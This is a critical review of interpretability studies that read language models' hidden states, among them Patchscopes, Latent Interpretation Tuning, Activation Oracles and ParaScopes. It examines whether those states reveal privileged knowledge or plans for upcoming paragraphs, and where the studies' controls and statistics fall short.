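Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether such readouts reveal anything about the original model beyond its input. They call information "privileged" if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They compared Patchscopes with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the receiving model to answer questions about the states of all the tokens in a text together.

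Their simplest test removes the states altogether. They gave the receiving model the original text and the question in ordinary words, on six sets of factual questions from earlier work, such as the currency of a country or the maker of a product. Average accuracies were:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

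These questions can't show whether a method reads the original model's knowledge, because a model that sees only the text answers them at least as well. The Patchscopes scores are also generous, because Li and colleagues followed the usual practice of inserting each state at all 32 layers of the receiving Llama model in turn and counting the question as correct if any output contained the answer. The results are unstable as well. When they ran the same experiment one item after another instead of in parallel on separate processors, the Llama average for Patchscopes rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

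To measure how much of the input text survives in the states, Li and colleagues then trained models on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 states. Reconstruction from the states of all the tokens was nearly word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping phrases. The best score from a single state was 13, but the single state still preserved the kind of statement while losing the particulars. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and a release date of May 2, 2003 came back as September 23, 2003. They had to stop training the single-state model before it converged, so 13 is probably not the limit.

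Answers based on the single-state reconstructions were as accurate as those from Patchscopes on about half of the six tasks. Restricting Patchscopes to one original layer and one receiving layer makes the test fairer to the reconstructions. Its accuracy then fell to between 0.06 and 0.16, below theirs in nearly every comparison. A readout can therefore look informative while conveying little more than an imprecise copy of the input.

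### Invented people

Testing which model's knowledge appears in the output requires facts that only one of the two models has learned. Li and colleagues created 72 fictional people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. They trained the original model, but not the receiving model, on about 36,000 biographies and interviews. The original model's prompt was "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the receiving prompt had the form "The country of origin for x".

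In the strictest version, the people's names and attributes were all made up, such as Thexyx Wyryx from Lumina. The original model correctly completed statements about them in 50% to 92% of cases, depending on the attribute. Patchscopes and LIT both scored zero on all six attributes.

In another version the names were ordinary and the researchers shuffled the attributes, so that Mohammad Aziz came from France. For 3% of the people, LIT named the country that the original model had learned, and for 94% it named the stereotypical country, which for Aziz would be Pakistan. Patchscopes seemed to do better on sports (0.24) and board games (0.27), but a model with no transplanted state scored 0.19 on both when given as many attempts as Patchscopes had.

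The zeros show a failure to read the hidden state only if that state held the attribute, and it may not have. Nothing in "My name is Thexyx Wyryx" requires a model to compute the person's favourite drink. In a follow-up with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original model's states. Its accuracy was only 0.18 to 0.38, where guessing would give about 0.10 if all the answers were equally common, so the states held the attributes only faintly, if at all.

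The follow-up produced a stronger result by training the receiving model on the invented facts. Patchscopes averaged 0.35 over the six attributes when the original model had also learned the facts, and 0.37 when it had not, although a faithful readout should have scored zero in the second case. LIT averaged 0.24 and 0.27, respectively. Some of these correct answers must be lucky guesses among ten options, particularly for Patchscopes, which had 32 attempts. But the scores don't depend on whether the original model knew the facts, so the receiving model must be supplying the answers, either by recognising a name in the state or by guessing.

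An appendix to the same paper comes closer to testing for upcoming text. The original text lists a person's country and tastes and ends with "Their name is", so the model would write the name next. The original model had learned the shuffled facts and the receiving model the unshuffled ones, so the receiving model had seen the names but could not infer them from these attributes. With states from layers 30 and 31 of 32, part of the right name appeared in 14% of outputs. No part of it appeared when neither model had learned the shuffled facts. The complete name did not appear in either case. When both models had learned the shuffled facts, the complete name appeared in 15% to 19% of outputs. Li and colleagues attribute the 14% to the prompt and to the parameters the two models share. A simpler explanation is that by the last layers the state already holds the next token, as it does in any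 language model, and the transplant passes it on.

### Trained readers

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) partly answered this criticism. They trained receiving models on about a million examples, including questions about text properties and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the tokens whose states the model received. They then applied these receiving models to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The receiving model named the word from the states 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that inspects a model's internals. It had not been trained on states from any fine-tuned model, and the word did not occur in the input, so it could not have used its own knowledge to work out which word belonged to which version.

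This shows that a transplant can convey something only the original model has learned, at least when the receiving model has been suitably trained. It doesn't show that the untrained readouts Li and colleagues tested can do the same, and four out of five secret words still went unnamed. For upcoming text, the prediction task raises the same concern about learned correlations as a learned prompt does.

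Later work distinguishes what the hidden state encodes from what the model outputs when describing it. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) gives the example of a text about purple broccoli. The state of "broccoli" encodes the colour purple, yet the model describing it still outputs "green", because that is the usual association. The paper proposes adjusting the output probabilities to give more weight to the context and less to the usual association. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws a similar distinction for trained readers. It measures separately whether a concept can be decoded from the state and whether the reader names it.

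### Describing a state and continuing a text

Much of this criticism concerns prompts that ask a question. A prompt such as "The official currency of x" limits the answer to currencies before any state is inserted, and a favourite sport is easy to guess. The wording also affects the answer. From a text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, Patchscopes at one layer produced the UAE dirham when the prompt asked for the official currency and the peso when it asked for the monetary unit. Both answers are fluent but unrelated to New Zealand. A bare double newline contains no question, so it cannot suggest an answer in this way. Future Lens falls in between, because some of its English prompts introduce a description of the state, but Pal and colleagues score the result as a continuation.

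The paragraph experiments also avoid the mismatch between two models' knowledge, since the same model writes both texts. However, a match on a detail such as the lighthouse at Alexandria may still come from the model's habits rather than from the hidden state, which would make the state seem to carry information about text further ahead than it does.

The broccoli example shows that the receiving model's habits can also hide what a state carries. If the original run was about to write something unusual about lighthouses, the state might carry that information, but the receiving run might still write something ordinary. Leftover information about the input is also a problem for continuations, because a single state preserves a blurred copy of the text, which could be enough to set the subject and style of a new paragraph.

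### Control transplants

A receiving run with no transplant needs as many attempts as the transplant gets, as the results for sports and board games show. Transplanting a state from an unrelated text tests for effects that any state of that kind would have, such as signalling the start of a new paragraph. With shuffled states, the experimenter uses every state in the test set but compares each output with the wrong target. Format, length and typical subject matter are the same for right and wrong pairs, so only information specific to a text can make the right pairs score higher.

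Even if the lighthouse state beats all of these controls, the receiving model could still be building its output from a slight cue. A state from a text about volcanoes differs from the lighthouse state in topic, so a better score for the lighthouse state may mean only that the topic was transferred. A stricter control would use a state from another text that is also about to turn to lighthouses, but to a different aspect of them. If the two states produce equally good matches, the transplant has conveyed only the topic.

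Studies of future text have used these controls unevenly. Pal and colleagues did not test states from unrelated texts, and their bigram counts substitute for an untouched run. The paragraph experiments on Gemma 2 9B and the later *ParaScopes* work used revealed-token baselines, which address the thin cue more directly than an untouched run does. *ParaScopes* also scored the blank prompt and tested layers mixed from two texts, which comes close to an unrelated-state control but covers only one pair of topics.

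## Gemma 2 9B: carrying a paragraph's topic in the double newline

Pochinkov and colleagues presented *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* in 2024 at MINT, a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The study used one model, Gemma 2 9B, and moved a token's hidden state into a new prompt, a method that needs no training.

### Twenty requests and a thousand answers

Every text in the study answered a request for two passages of equal length on two different topics, without headings or additional comments. An answer was therefore normally two paragraphs with one paragraph break between them. Pochinkov and colleagues used 20 of these requests, each with its own pair of topics, and generated 50 answers to each at a temperature of 0.3. Answers to the same request tend to be similar at such a low temperature.

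They first examined attention in the 1,000 answers. Near the change of topic, tokens attended almost exclusively to earlier tokens in their own paragraph. Over the first 18 of Gemma's 42 layers, attention outputs became more alike within a paragraph and less alike between paragraphs, and this contrast faded from about layer 30. This suggests that the model registers the switch of topic, but doesn't show where the new topic comes from. The attention map covers positions close to the switch and combines all heads and layers, so a few heads that attend to the user's request could easily go unnoticed.

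In the main experiment, they transplanted the paragraph-break token's states at all layers into a neutral prompt. They compared the resulting texts with texts generated from the neutral prompt alone and from the neutral prompt plus one or two revealed tokens. They scored each text by its cosine distance to the original second paragraph (lower is better), computed with the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2.

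| Text generated from | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Share of the transplant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.973 | 0.060 | 0% |
| Neutral prompt and one revealed token | 0.616 | 0.293 | 47% |
| Neutral prompt and two revealed tokens | 0.303 | 0.239 | 88% |
| Transplant at all layers | 0.214 | 0.210 | 100% |

The last column is calculated from the published means. The transplant lowers the distance by 0.973 − 0.214 = 0.759, and two revealed tokens lower it by 0.973 − 0.303 = 0.670, which is 88% of the transplant's reduction.

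### What the two tokens give away

The study's most solid result is that the transplant beats the one-token baseline by 0.402. Because that baseline accounts for the transplant's head start on the first token, the gap means that the state carried something useful beyond that token.

Revealing the second token lowers the distance by another 0.313, which removes most of this lead. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that most of the information, but not all of it, seems to lie in the first two tokens. Two tokens are often enough to name a subject. For example, a paragraph in their appendix opens with "Renewable energy sources", and a model given "Renewable energy" can largely infer the topic without a hidden state.

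The remaining lead of 0.089 could have several causes. If a topic's name is longer than two tokens, a state that holds the whole name will beat the baseline even if it holds nothing else. The state may also carry the form of the answer, such as its length and plain expository style, which a bare double newline doesn't supply. Or it may carry a plan for the paragraph's content, but the averages can't separate this possibility from the others.

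The study did not measure the average distance between two answers to the same request, so it is unclear how much of the transplant's distance of 0.214 comes from random sampling. If that average is around 0.2, the transplant did about as well as the full context, but if it is close to 0.05, the transplant lost a good deal.

In this table, the transplant's standard deviation is almost as large as its mean. A cosine distance can't be negative in theory, so the distribution must be lopsided. Most transplants were probably close to the original and a minority far from it, so the mean probably describes neither group well.

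Embedding models can also be strongly biased towards the start of a text. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text at different places in documents and removed sentences from others. Insertions at the start lowered the similarity to the original document by up to 12.3% more than insertions at the end. Documents that lost half their text from the middle still had a median similarity of 95% to the full version. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found the same tendency in most of the embedding models it tested. For one widely used model, the similarity between a full text and its opening segment was 0.87 on one dataset, compared with 0.73 for its final segment.

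Lee and colleagues did not test all-mpnet-base-v2, and the paragraphs in the Gemma study were probably shorter than many of the documents they used. But if all-mpnet-base-v2 has the same bias, a generated paragraph with the right first sentence and unrelated later sentences would still score well. The score would then not show whether the state specified the later sentences, which one would want to know before calling the paragraph planned.

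### A requested topic or a planned paragraph

Pochinkov and colleagues present the transplant as evidence about the model's capacity to plan ahead. Their design makes planning hard to establish because the user's request already names the second paragraph's topic. If attention only copied that topic into the paragraph-break state, the state would hold a retrieved instruction, such as *now write about renewable energy*, rather than anything the model had composed.

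A retrieved instruction would be enough to produce the distances in the table. The receiving run would get the subject from the state and fill in the rest with what Gemma usually writes about it. The original run would do much the same, so the two paragraphs would be similar. A plan in a stronger sense would include decisions that the request left open, such as starting with the cost of solar panels, then covering the electricity grid and ending with government policy. The study doesn't measure such decisions.

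The 50 answers to each request cannot settle this. One could transplant the state from one answer and check whether the new text resembles that answer more than the other 49, but failing this test would not count against planning. The request is the same in all 50 cases, and the model makes its random choices in the second paragraph after the experimenter has saved the state, so the states can differ only because the first paragraphs are worded differently. No state could contain those later choices, and a real plan would probably be much the same for all 50 answers.

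A better control would give the model the neutral prompt followed by only the topic's name, with no transplant. If the texts it then wrote were as close to the originals as the transplanted ones, the state would need to hold only the name. The two-token baseline is close to this control when the paragraph opens with its topic, and it falls short of the transplant by only 0.089.

It is unclear how often the paragraphs opened by naming their topic. In their later forum post on *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov and colleagues say the same 20 requests forbade the model to mention either topic explicitly, because the first token would otherwise typically name it. The 2024 paper mentions no such rule. Its numbers fit its own account better, since two tokens would seldom reduce the distance from 0.973 to 0.303 if the paragraphs had to avoid naming their topic. Either way, the request names the topic, so the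 state's information about it could have come from there.

The forum post also distinguishes two kinds of steering. In *explicit steering*, a model represents what the later text should look like and returns towards it after a disturbance. In *implicit steering*, it follows well-learned patterns from each point to the next, and a disturbance may send it somewhere else. The post describes the evidence for explicit planning in the follow-up study's smaller model as weak. Combining a requested topic with Gemma's habits would also be closer to implicit steering, and the 2024 experiment doesn't disturb the text to test whether the model returns to a plan.

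### Storage, astrophysics and a disclaimer

In the appendix to the 2024 study, Pochinkov and colleagues tested more complex topics to see whether the paragraph-break state carried more than the next one or two tokens. They tried dozens of examples without running the full experiment and found that the state captured only part of the topic. The appendix includes three outputs generated from the transplanted state for each of three topics.

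For "Alternative energy storage", the original paragraph opens by calling it a crucial topic. All three transplanted texts open with "Alternative energy sources are becoming increasingly" and go on to solar panels, wind turbines and other ways of generating power, so they keep "Alternative energy" but lose "storage". In the original run, the model could read "storage" in the request, which was still in the context. The receiving run had only the transplanted state, and it continued "Alternative energy" with "sources", presumably the more common phrase.

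The astrophysics example lost more. The topic was recent findings in astrophysics, and the original paragraph began with "Astrophysics". Two transplanted texts began "Recent advancements in artificial intelligence", and the third was about the growing use of AI in healthcare. An all-layer transplant should pass on the original run's first-token probabilities unchanged, so if it worked as described, "Recent" was a likely opening in the original run too. With the request in view, the model could have continued from there to astrophysics. Without it, the model wrote about AI. The state seems to have kept the idea of recent results but lost the field, or at least the receiving run could not recover it.

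This failure is revealing because the first token, "Recent", could introduce almost any subject. The model could only get the topic of astrophysics from the transplanted state, through attention, and it did not in any of the three attempts.

Another example, on renewable energy sources, points the other way. All three transplanted texts began with a disclaimer that the information was for general knowledge or that AI in healthcare was still at an early stage. Two of them then continued with "Renewable energy sources are becoming increasingly popular", after more than twenty words unrelated to energy. Those words could not have suggested the topic, so it must have come from the transplanted state. The third text stayed with healthcare and never got to energy.

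The disclaimer case is therefore the clearest sign in the study that the state can influence text well beyond the second token. But it consists of two texts, and Pochinkov and colleagues call it very unusual. It shows only that a topic's name remained available for about twenty words. A stored instruction would have the same effect, since a model can use it at any later point.

In several of the failed texts, Gemma wrote about artificial intelligence, often in healthcare. This looks like a default subject when the model has little information, much as untrained Patchscopes readouts fell back on common associations. The mean distances can't show how often this happened with the 20 main requests, but a few total misses of this kind would explain the lopsided spread.

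### Twenty requests behind one t-test

Pochinkov and colleagues tested the difference between the transplant and the two-token baseline with a t-test, which compares a difference in means with the variation one would expect by chance. They report *t* = −8.79 and *p* = 3.19 × 10⁻¹⁸. The published means and standard deviations reproduce the result almost exactly if one treats each group as 1,000 independent texts:

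$$t = \frac{0.214 - 0.303}{\sqrt{(0.210^2 + 0.239^2)/1000}} \approx \frac{-0.089}{0.0101} \approx -8.8$$

But the 1,000 texts are 50 answers to each of 20 requests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that several answers to one question are not independent draws, so a standard error that treats them as independent is wrong. It recommends a clustered standard error, which accounts for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. If they are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on one reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.10 times on another.

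Biologists call this problem pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example with ten measurements on each of two rats. Treating the twenty measurements as independent yields *p* = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, while accounting for the number of rats yields *p* = 0.287.

The Gemma study differs from this example in that every request supplies texts of both kinds. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015) simulated this type of design in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*. When the effect size varied between groups and the analysis ignored it, the false positive rate rose from the intended 5% to as much as 20–50%. When only the general level of the scores varied and the effect was constant, ignoring the groups made real effects harder to detect. Ignoring topics in the Gemma study could therefore cause either error, depending on whether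 the transplant's advantage is similar for all topics. The appendix examples make that similarity doubtful, since the state carried renewable energy through a disclaimer in two attempts out of three and astrophysics in none.

If all 50 answers to a request scored alike, and a request's score with the transplant were unrelated to its score with two revealed tokens, the effective sample would be 20 and *t* would fall by a factor of about seven to 1.25, which is not significant. This rough bound is pessimistic because topics that are easy for one method are probably easy for the other. If the standard error instead grew by a factor of 3.05, as Miller found on the reading test, *t* would be about 2.9 and the difference would still be significant.

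Under the same pessimistic assumptions, the lead over one revealed token has a *t* value of about 5, so the evidence that the state carries more than the first token holds up well. The evidence that it carries more than the first two tokens is uncertain, and the published *p*-value greatly overstates its strength.

Averaging the difference within each request and testing the 20 averages would repair the analysis without generating new text. Aarts and colleagues prefer a multilevel model, which estimates the variation between groups along with the effect. In their 2026 patching study, Ma and Rui report cluster bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling whole groups of related outputs. None of these methods can make up for the small number of topics. If Pochinkov and colleagues had 500 answers to each request, they would know more about these 20 topic pairs but hardly more about any others.

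### Text without a change of topic

Pochinkov and colleagues tested only one model, although they expect the findings to hold for other transformers. They say their methods are unsuited to explaining sensitive or high-stakes systems. They also note that abrupt changes of topic are not typical of real text, and propose repeating the experiment on cohesive writing. They further propose looking for information about sections beyond the next paragraph, which this study could not have found because each request asked for only two paragraphs.

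Cohesive text would remove the main confound, which is that the model can copy the next paragraph's topic from the instruction. Suppose the user asks only for an essay on lighthouses, and the model writes one paragraph about their construction and the next about their keepers. If transplanting the state at the paragraph break made the receiving run write about keepers, that would be evidence that the model had chosen the topic itself, because the request doesn't mention keepers.

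The same change brings back the leftover content that the abrupt switch was meant to exclude, because any paragraph about lighthouses would be fairly close to the target, even if it didn't mention keepers. The experiment would need control states from other lighthouse essays, taken just before they turn to lamps or shipwrecks, and a measure fine enough to tell these paragraphs apart.

Another design would keep the sharp break but leave the second topic open. The user would ask for a paragraph on baking bread and then one on any unrelated subject. The new subject would not appear in the request or the first paragraph, so a match could come only from the model's choice. Running the original prompt many times from the same paragraph break would also show when the model makes that choice. If nearly all the continuations took up one subject, the state and the context before it had already determined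 it. If the continuations covered many subjects, random sampling of the first few tokens determined the choice, and no transplant could have recovered it from the break.

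## ParaScopes: reconstructing whole paragraphs from Llama 3.2 3B

Every request in the Gemma study named two unrelated topics, so the study could not show what a paragraph-break token carries when a text stays on one subject. *ParaScopes*, which Pochinkov and colleagues published in November 2025, takes its paragraphs from continuous articles instead. It uses Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which has about a third as many parameters as Gemma 2 9B. The researchers read each state both with the same untrained transplant as before and with a trained map that predicts a numerical summary of the next paragraph.

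### Planning as content that one can decode

Pochinkov and colleagues reason that a model probably needs some representation of upcoming content to keep several paragraphs on topic. Under their Planning Decodability Hypothesis, upcoming content counts as planned if one can decode it before the model writes it, whether it is a paragraph or a whole document. They set aside whether this is planning in the human sense. They call any method that decodes such content better than chance a residual stream decoder, and a ParaScope is one that decodes the next paragraph.

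ParaScopes acknowledges two problems. A sufficiently complex decoder may infer a plan that the model doesn't have, because it has learned what kind of text usually comes next. After training on thousands of recipes, for instance, it could produce cooking instructions from a state that encodes only the end of an ingredient list. Failing to decode something also doesn't show that it is absent, since the state may hold it in a form the decoder can't read.

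"Better than chance" is also an easy standard to meet. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, list ParaScopes among the studies that treat successful decoding as planning. They object that if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a decoder could predict many of its future tokens, but counting in twos takes no planning. They call it planning only if an internal representation causes the model both to produce a particular word or concept later and to write a lead-up that makes that word or concept fit.

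A successful transplant partly meets the first condition, because the inserted state causes the new text in the receiving run. The state may matter less in the original run, though. ParaScopes doesn't test the second condition.

### Articles that the model wrote itself

The experiment needed paragraphs that Llama was likely to write. Pochinkov and colleagues took passages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and had Gemma 2 27B turn each into a writing request that specified the type of text, a title, a deliberately vague list of topics and an approximate length. Llama 3.2 3B then answered the requests at a temperature of 0.3. This gave up to a million texts, which the researchers split at every double newline into about ten million paragraphs.

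A "paragraph" in this dataset is therefore any text between two double newlines, including a heading or a single line of a list. These short pieces affect the scores because a similarity measure has very little text to compare in a three-word heading.

With continuous articles, the hidden state can also contain content left over from earlier text, a problem the Gemma study avoided. When Llama reaches a paragraph break in an article on migraines, it has already processed the title and all the preceding text, so the state may hold the subject for that reason alone.

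### Continuing a text and predicting a vector

Pochinkov and colleagues call the untrained method the continuation ParaScope. It is the all-layer transplant from the Gemma study, with the same neutral prompt and a limit of 128 generated tokens. Because it isn't trained, it can't have learned correlations from the dataset, but its probabilities for the first generated token are the same as in the original run.

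The second reader relies on a text autoencoder. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* describes how one part of such a model encodes a text as a single vector and another part decodes the vector into approximately the same text. Pochinkov and colleagues used SONAR, an autoencoder from Meta whose vectors have 1,024 entries. Unlike an ordinary embedding model, SONAR can turn a predicted vector into a readable paragraph.

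The reader works in three steps.

1. Take what each attention step and each feed-forward step added to the paragraph-break state in the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers. That makes 24 vectors of 3,072 numbers, or 73,728 numbers in all. Rescale each number by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation over roughly 100,000 paragraphs.
2. Multiply the rescaled numbers $\tilde{x}$ by a trained matrix to predict the SONAR vector of the paragraph that Llama wrote next:

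$$\hat{s} = W\tilde{x} + b$$

3. Decode $\hat{s}$ into text with SONAR's decoder.

The researchers trained $W$ on 100,000 paragraphs. Although the map is linear, its roughly 75 million entries can store a lot about what typical paragraphs in these articles look like. But like a learned prompt, $W$ is the same for every paragraph. It can supply the general style of a closing paragraph, but the information that this one is about migraines has to come from the state. The researchers also tried a more flexible network with a hidden layer of 8,192 units, and it did no better.

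The 12 layers include the last one, where the model finalizes its next-token prediction, so the autoencoder method can learn to use the first token of the coming paragraph. The continuation method does this automatically.

### Similarity scores

Pochinkov and colleagues compared each method's output with Llama's original paragraph, using an embedding model from the Qwen 3 family. In an appendix, they repeated the comparison with all-mpnet-base-v2, the model used in the Gemma study. They also used BLEURT, a trained measure of how well one text conveys the meaning of another.

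| Text from | Qwen 3 similarity | all-mpnet similarity | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | – | 0.192 |
| Continuation method | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.364 |
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.396 |
| Autoencoder method | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.404 |
| Regeneration with full context | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.619 |
| Original paragraph, encoded and decoded | 0.94 | – | – |

The last row shows how much SONAR itself loses. Its score is higher than regeneration's because SONAR gets the original paragraph, while regeneration has to write a new one.

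Both methods score well above the blank prompt and far below regeneration. On the Qwen 3 scale, the blank prompt and regeneration are 0.62 apart. The continuation method covers 37% of that distance, five revealed tokens cover 48%, and the autoencoder method covers 56%. The continuation method therefore trails five revealed tokens by 0.07, and the autoencoder method leads them by 0.05. With all-mpnet, these gaps are 0.11 and 0.07. The order is the same on all three measures, but on BLEURT the autoencoder method leads five revealed tokens by only 0.008, and the standard deviations exceed 0.1. With all-mpnet, the standard deviations are about 0.20 for both methods, so scores vary much more between individual paragraphs than the averages differ.

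### Subject and details

Similarity scores don't show what two texts have in common, so Pochinkov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade each pair against a rubric, writing a short justification before each score. On the subject scale, the maximum of 4 means an identical focus, and a 2 means a related general domain (the rubric's example is history and archaeology). On the details scale, which has a maximum of 3, a 1 means the texts share basic details without specifics, and a 2 means they also share some supporting facts.

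| Text from | Subject: related domain or closer | Details: at least minimal | Details: at least moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 4% | – | – |
| Continuation method | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Five revealed tokens | – | 55% | 17% |
| Ten revealed tokens | 51% | – | – |
| Autoencoder method | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Regeneration | 99% | – | 79% |

The autoencoder method is much better than the continuation method at the subject and much worse at the details, probably because of how the two methods produce text. Many different paragraphs could follow any given state, and a linear map fitted to all of them tends towards their average. Nearly all of them share the subject, so it survives the averaging, while the facts that differ between them cancel out. The continuation method writes one particular paragraph, as Llama would, so it can get some facts right when it has the right subject, but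 the whole paragraph is wrong when it doesn't. This fits Pochinkov and colleagues' impression from reading the outputs that the continuation method often either misses completely or comes quite close.

The gap of 33 percentage points on the subject also suggests that a transplant can fail even when the state contains the subject. The continuation method has access to all the layers the autoencoder method uses, and more. If a linear map can recover the subject from the state in three cases out of four, the state usually contains it, and the receiving run often fails to use it. The untrained transplant therefore underestimates what the paragraph-break token holds, much as the English prompts in Future Lens did.

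Regeneration, in which Llama writes the paragraph again with the full context, reaches moderate detail in only 79% of cases. In the rest, the new paragraph has noticeably different facts from the original. Random sampling seems to settle some of these facts after the paragraph break, so no method could recover them from the state.

### Migraines, sleep and a conference without a name

The paper's appendix shows five randomly selected paragraphs with the output of both methods. One original begins "Understanding your migraine triggers is the first step towards managing your symptoms" and then recommends acting on one's individual triggers. The continuation method's version also begins with "Understanding" but is about sleep. It recommends a consistent sleep schedule and ends with a call to take the first step towards better sleep.

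The new text kept the opening word, the health subject, the tone of friendly advice and the "first step", but it dropped migraines. The opening word came with the transplant, and once a health article has begun a closing paragraph with "Understanding", the other features are quite likely to follow. Sleep may be a common default topic for Llama, or it may be left over from earlier in the article, since irregular sleep is a well-known migraine trigger. Neither explanation requires the state to hold anything about the next paragraph.

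The autoencoder method's version does mention migraines. It says that understanding one's "migraine disorders" is a key to managing and preventing symptoms, then repeats this in slightly different words for two more sentences. The hidden state evidently contained the topic, although the continuation method did not recover it.

In another case, the original describes the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto, with its dates, more than 200 participants and several notable guests. The continuation method wrote a template about a groundbreaking conference that brought together leading experts, with bracketed blanks for the year, date, location, field, speakers and number of delegates. The state seems to have conveyed that the text was a report on a conference, but not which conference. The transplant did not cause the blanks, because the model also left one in place of a speaker's name in one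 of the five original paragraphs.

The autoencoder method turned the event into the "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne. The field is right, and the name and year are close but wrong. Li and colleagues found the same kind of error when they reconstructed input text from a single state and one football stadium became another. Their models were recovering text that the original model had already read, and the autoencoder method may have been doing the same here if the conference's name was in the title or an earlier paragraph.

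Some details in the original paragraph could hardly have been recovered from the hidden state by any method, because Llama presumably made them up as it generated the text. For example, the paragraph calls Margaret Atwood a Nobel laureate, which she was not in 2015.

The continuation method did no better on the remaining three examples. A paragraph about new rules for crowdfunding became one about quantum computing. The new text opens with "Overall" and the original with "In the meantime", although the transplant should leave the first-token probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.3, a token half as probable as the most likely one is sampled about a tenth as often, so "Overall" was probably a close competitor in the original run too. A concluding quotation from a storage company's president became the heading "Expected outcomes:", and a conclusion about the concept of nothingness became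 one about meritocracy.

The continuation method missed the specific subject in all five cases. This is consistent with the judge's figure of 43% for a related domain, since a paragraph on sleep might well count as related to one on migraines.

### An outline of the whole article

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested whether the hidden state before a document's first word carries information about the whole document. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model condense each generated text into a numbered outline of at most five points, then encoded the outline with SONAR. They trained the same kind of linear map as before to predict the outline's SONAR vector from the hidden state at the newline after the request. As a reference, Gemma 3 27B wrote its own outlines from the full text.

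The results were weak. The judge found at least a minor match in subject for 61% of the predicted outlines and at least a moderate one for 54%. Only 24% shared even minimal detail, which required just one common concept. Pochinkov and colleagues compare this with 52% for the next paragraph, but they probably meant 57%, since their earlier results give 57% for the autoencoder method and 52% for the continuation method. The outline result is less than half of either figure.

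The sample outlines are mostly poor. For an article about student loans, the predicted outline begins with "1st Grade School Expenditure" and soon repeats "Increased Expenditure" until it ends. For an article on *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about a metre tall, the outline is about the discovery of small dinosaurs. The best one, on waterfowl along the Pacific coast, gets the birds and the region right and, like the true outline, mentions habitats and monitoring, but it leaves out the species whose numbers rose or fell.

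Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model either doesn't plan at this scale or doesn't hold the plan in a form that a linear map can read. They lean towards the first explanation because of their later experiments on where information about the next paragraph appears. However, in 39% of cases the predicted outline had no detectable connection with the subject, even though the request had just stated the title. Llama could read that title and would hardly write about something else so often. Since the map missed a subject that was certainly available to the model, its failure to recover an outline is weak evidence that the model had none.

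The map could fail for several ordinary reasons. SONAR was designed for sentences, so a nested list is an unusual input. Pochinkov and colleagues report how well SONAR reproduces a true paragraph after encoding and decoding it, but they do not report the same test for outlines. The last token of the request may also not need to hold the topics, because the model can attend to the request at any point while writing the article.

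The successes are not good evidence of planning either. The request contains the title and a list of topics, so the named-topic confound from the Gemma study fully applies. To show that the state held an outline the model had worked out for itself, the map would need to recover points that a reader could not have guessed from the request, and its 24% for minimal detail is far short of that.

### Five revealed tokens as a measure of distance

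The experiments did not measure how far into the next paragraph the state at the paragraph break carries information, although the paper's wording suggests they did. The abstract summarises the results as information "equivalent to 5+ tokens of future context", and the discussion describes a limited lookahead of five to ten tokens.

The "5+" figure applies only to the trained reader, the autoencoder method. This method scored above the baseline of five revealed tokens on the automatic measures, but it is also the one exposed to the first of the two problems the researchers admit. The continuation method scored below that baseline on both embedding models, on BLEURT and on both levels of detail.

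The equivalent number of tokens also changes with the question, so the same state, read in the same way, would have different horizons. The horizon would be more than ten tokens for subject, where the autoencoder method beat ten revealed tokens by 25 points. It would be about five for minimal detail, and fewer than five for moderate detail, where the method reached 3% against 17% for five revealed tokens.

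The nothingness example shows that two equal scores can arise in very different ways. The original and the transplanted text both begin "In conclusion, the concept of" and then differ. The state may have contributed only the information that a conclusion was due, and Llama's usual phrasing could have supplied the rest. The five or six matching tokens were the least informative in the paragraph. In the migraine example, the autoencoder method got the subject right but matched only the first three words exactly. An average over many such cases can equal the average for five revealed tokens even if the state doesn't specify five tokens in any of them.

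A more serious difficulty is that the baseline has less information about the past than the readers do. The revealed-token run starts from an empty prompt, while the paragraph-break state comes from a run that has processed the title, the list of topics and every paragraph so far. If the state holds only *article about migraines, now concluding*, it will do better on some paragraphs than the baseline given "Understanding your migraine", though nothing in it concerns the future. The comparison would then count this information about the past as if it were a number of known future tokens.

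*ParaScopes* lacks three controls. A fairer baseline would give the model the article's title as well as the first $k$ tokens. A second control would transplant the state from a different paragraph break in the same article. If that state produced text just as close to the target, the transplant would be recovering the article's subject and nothing specific to the next paragraph. The autoencoder method needs a similar check, with a map trained to predict the next paragraph's vector from the previous paragraph's vector alone.

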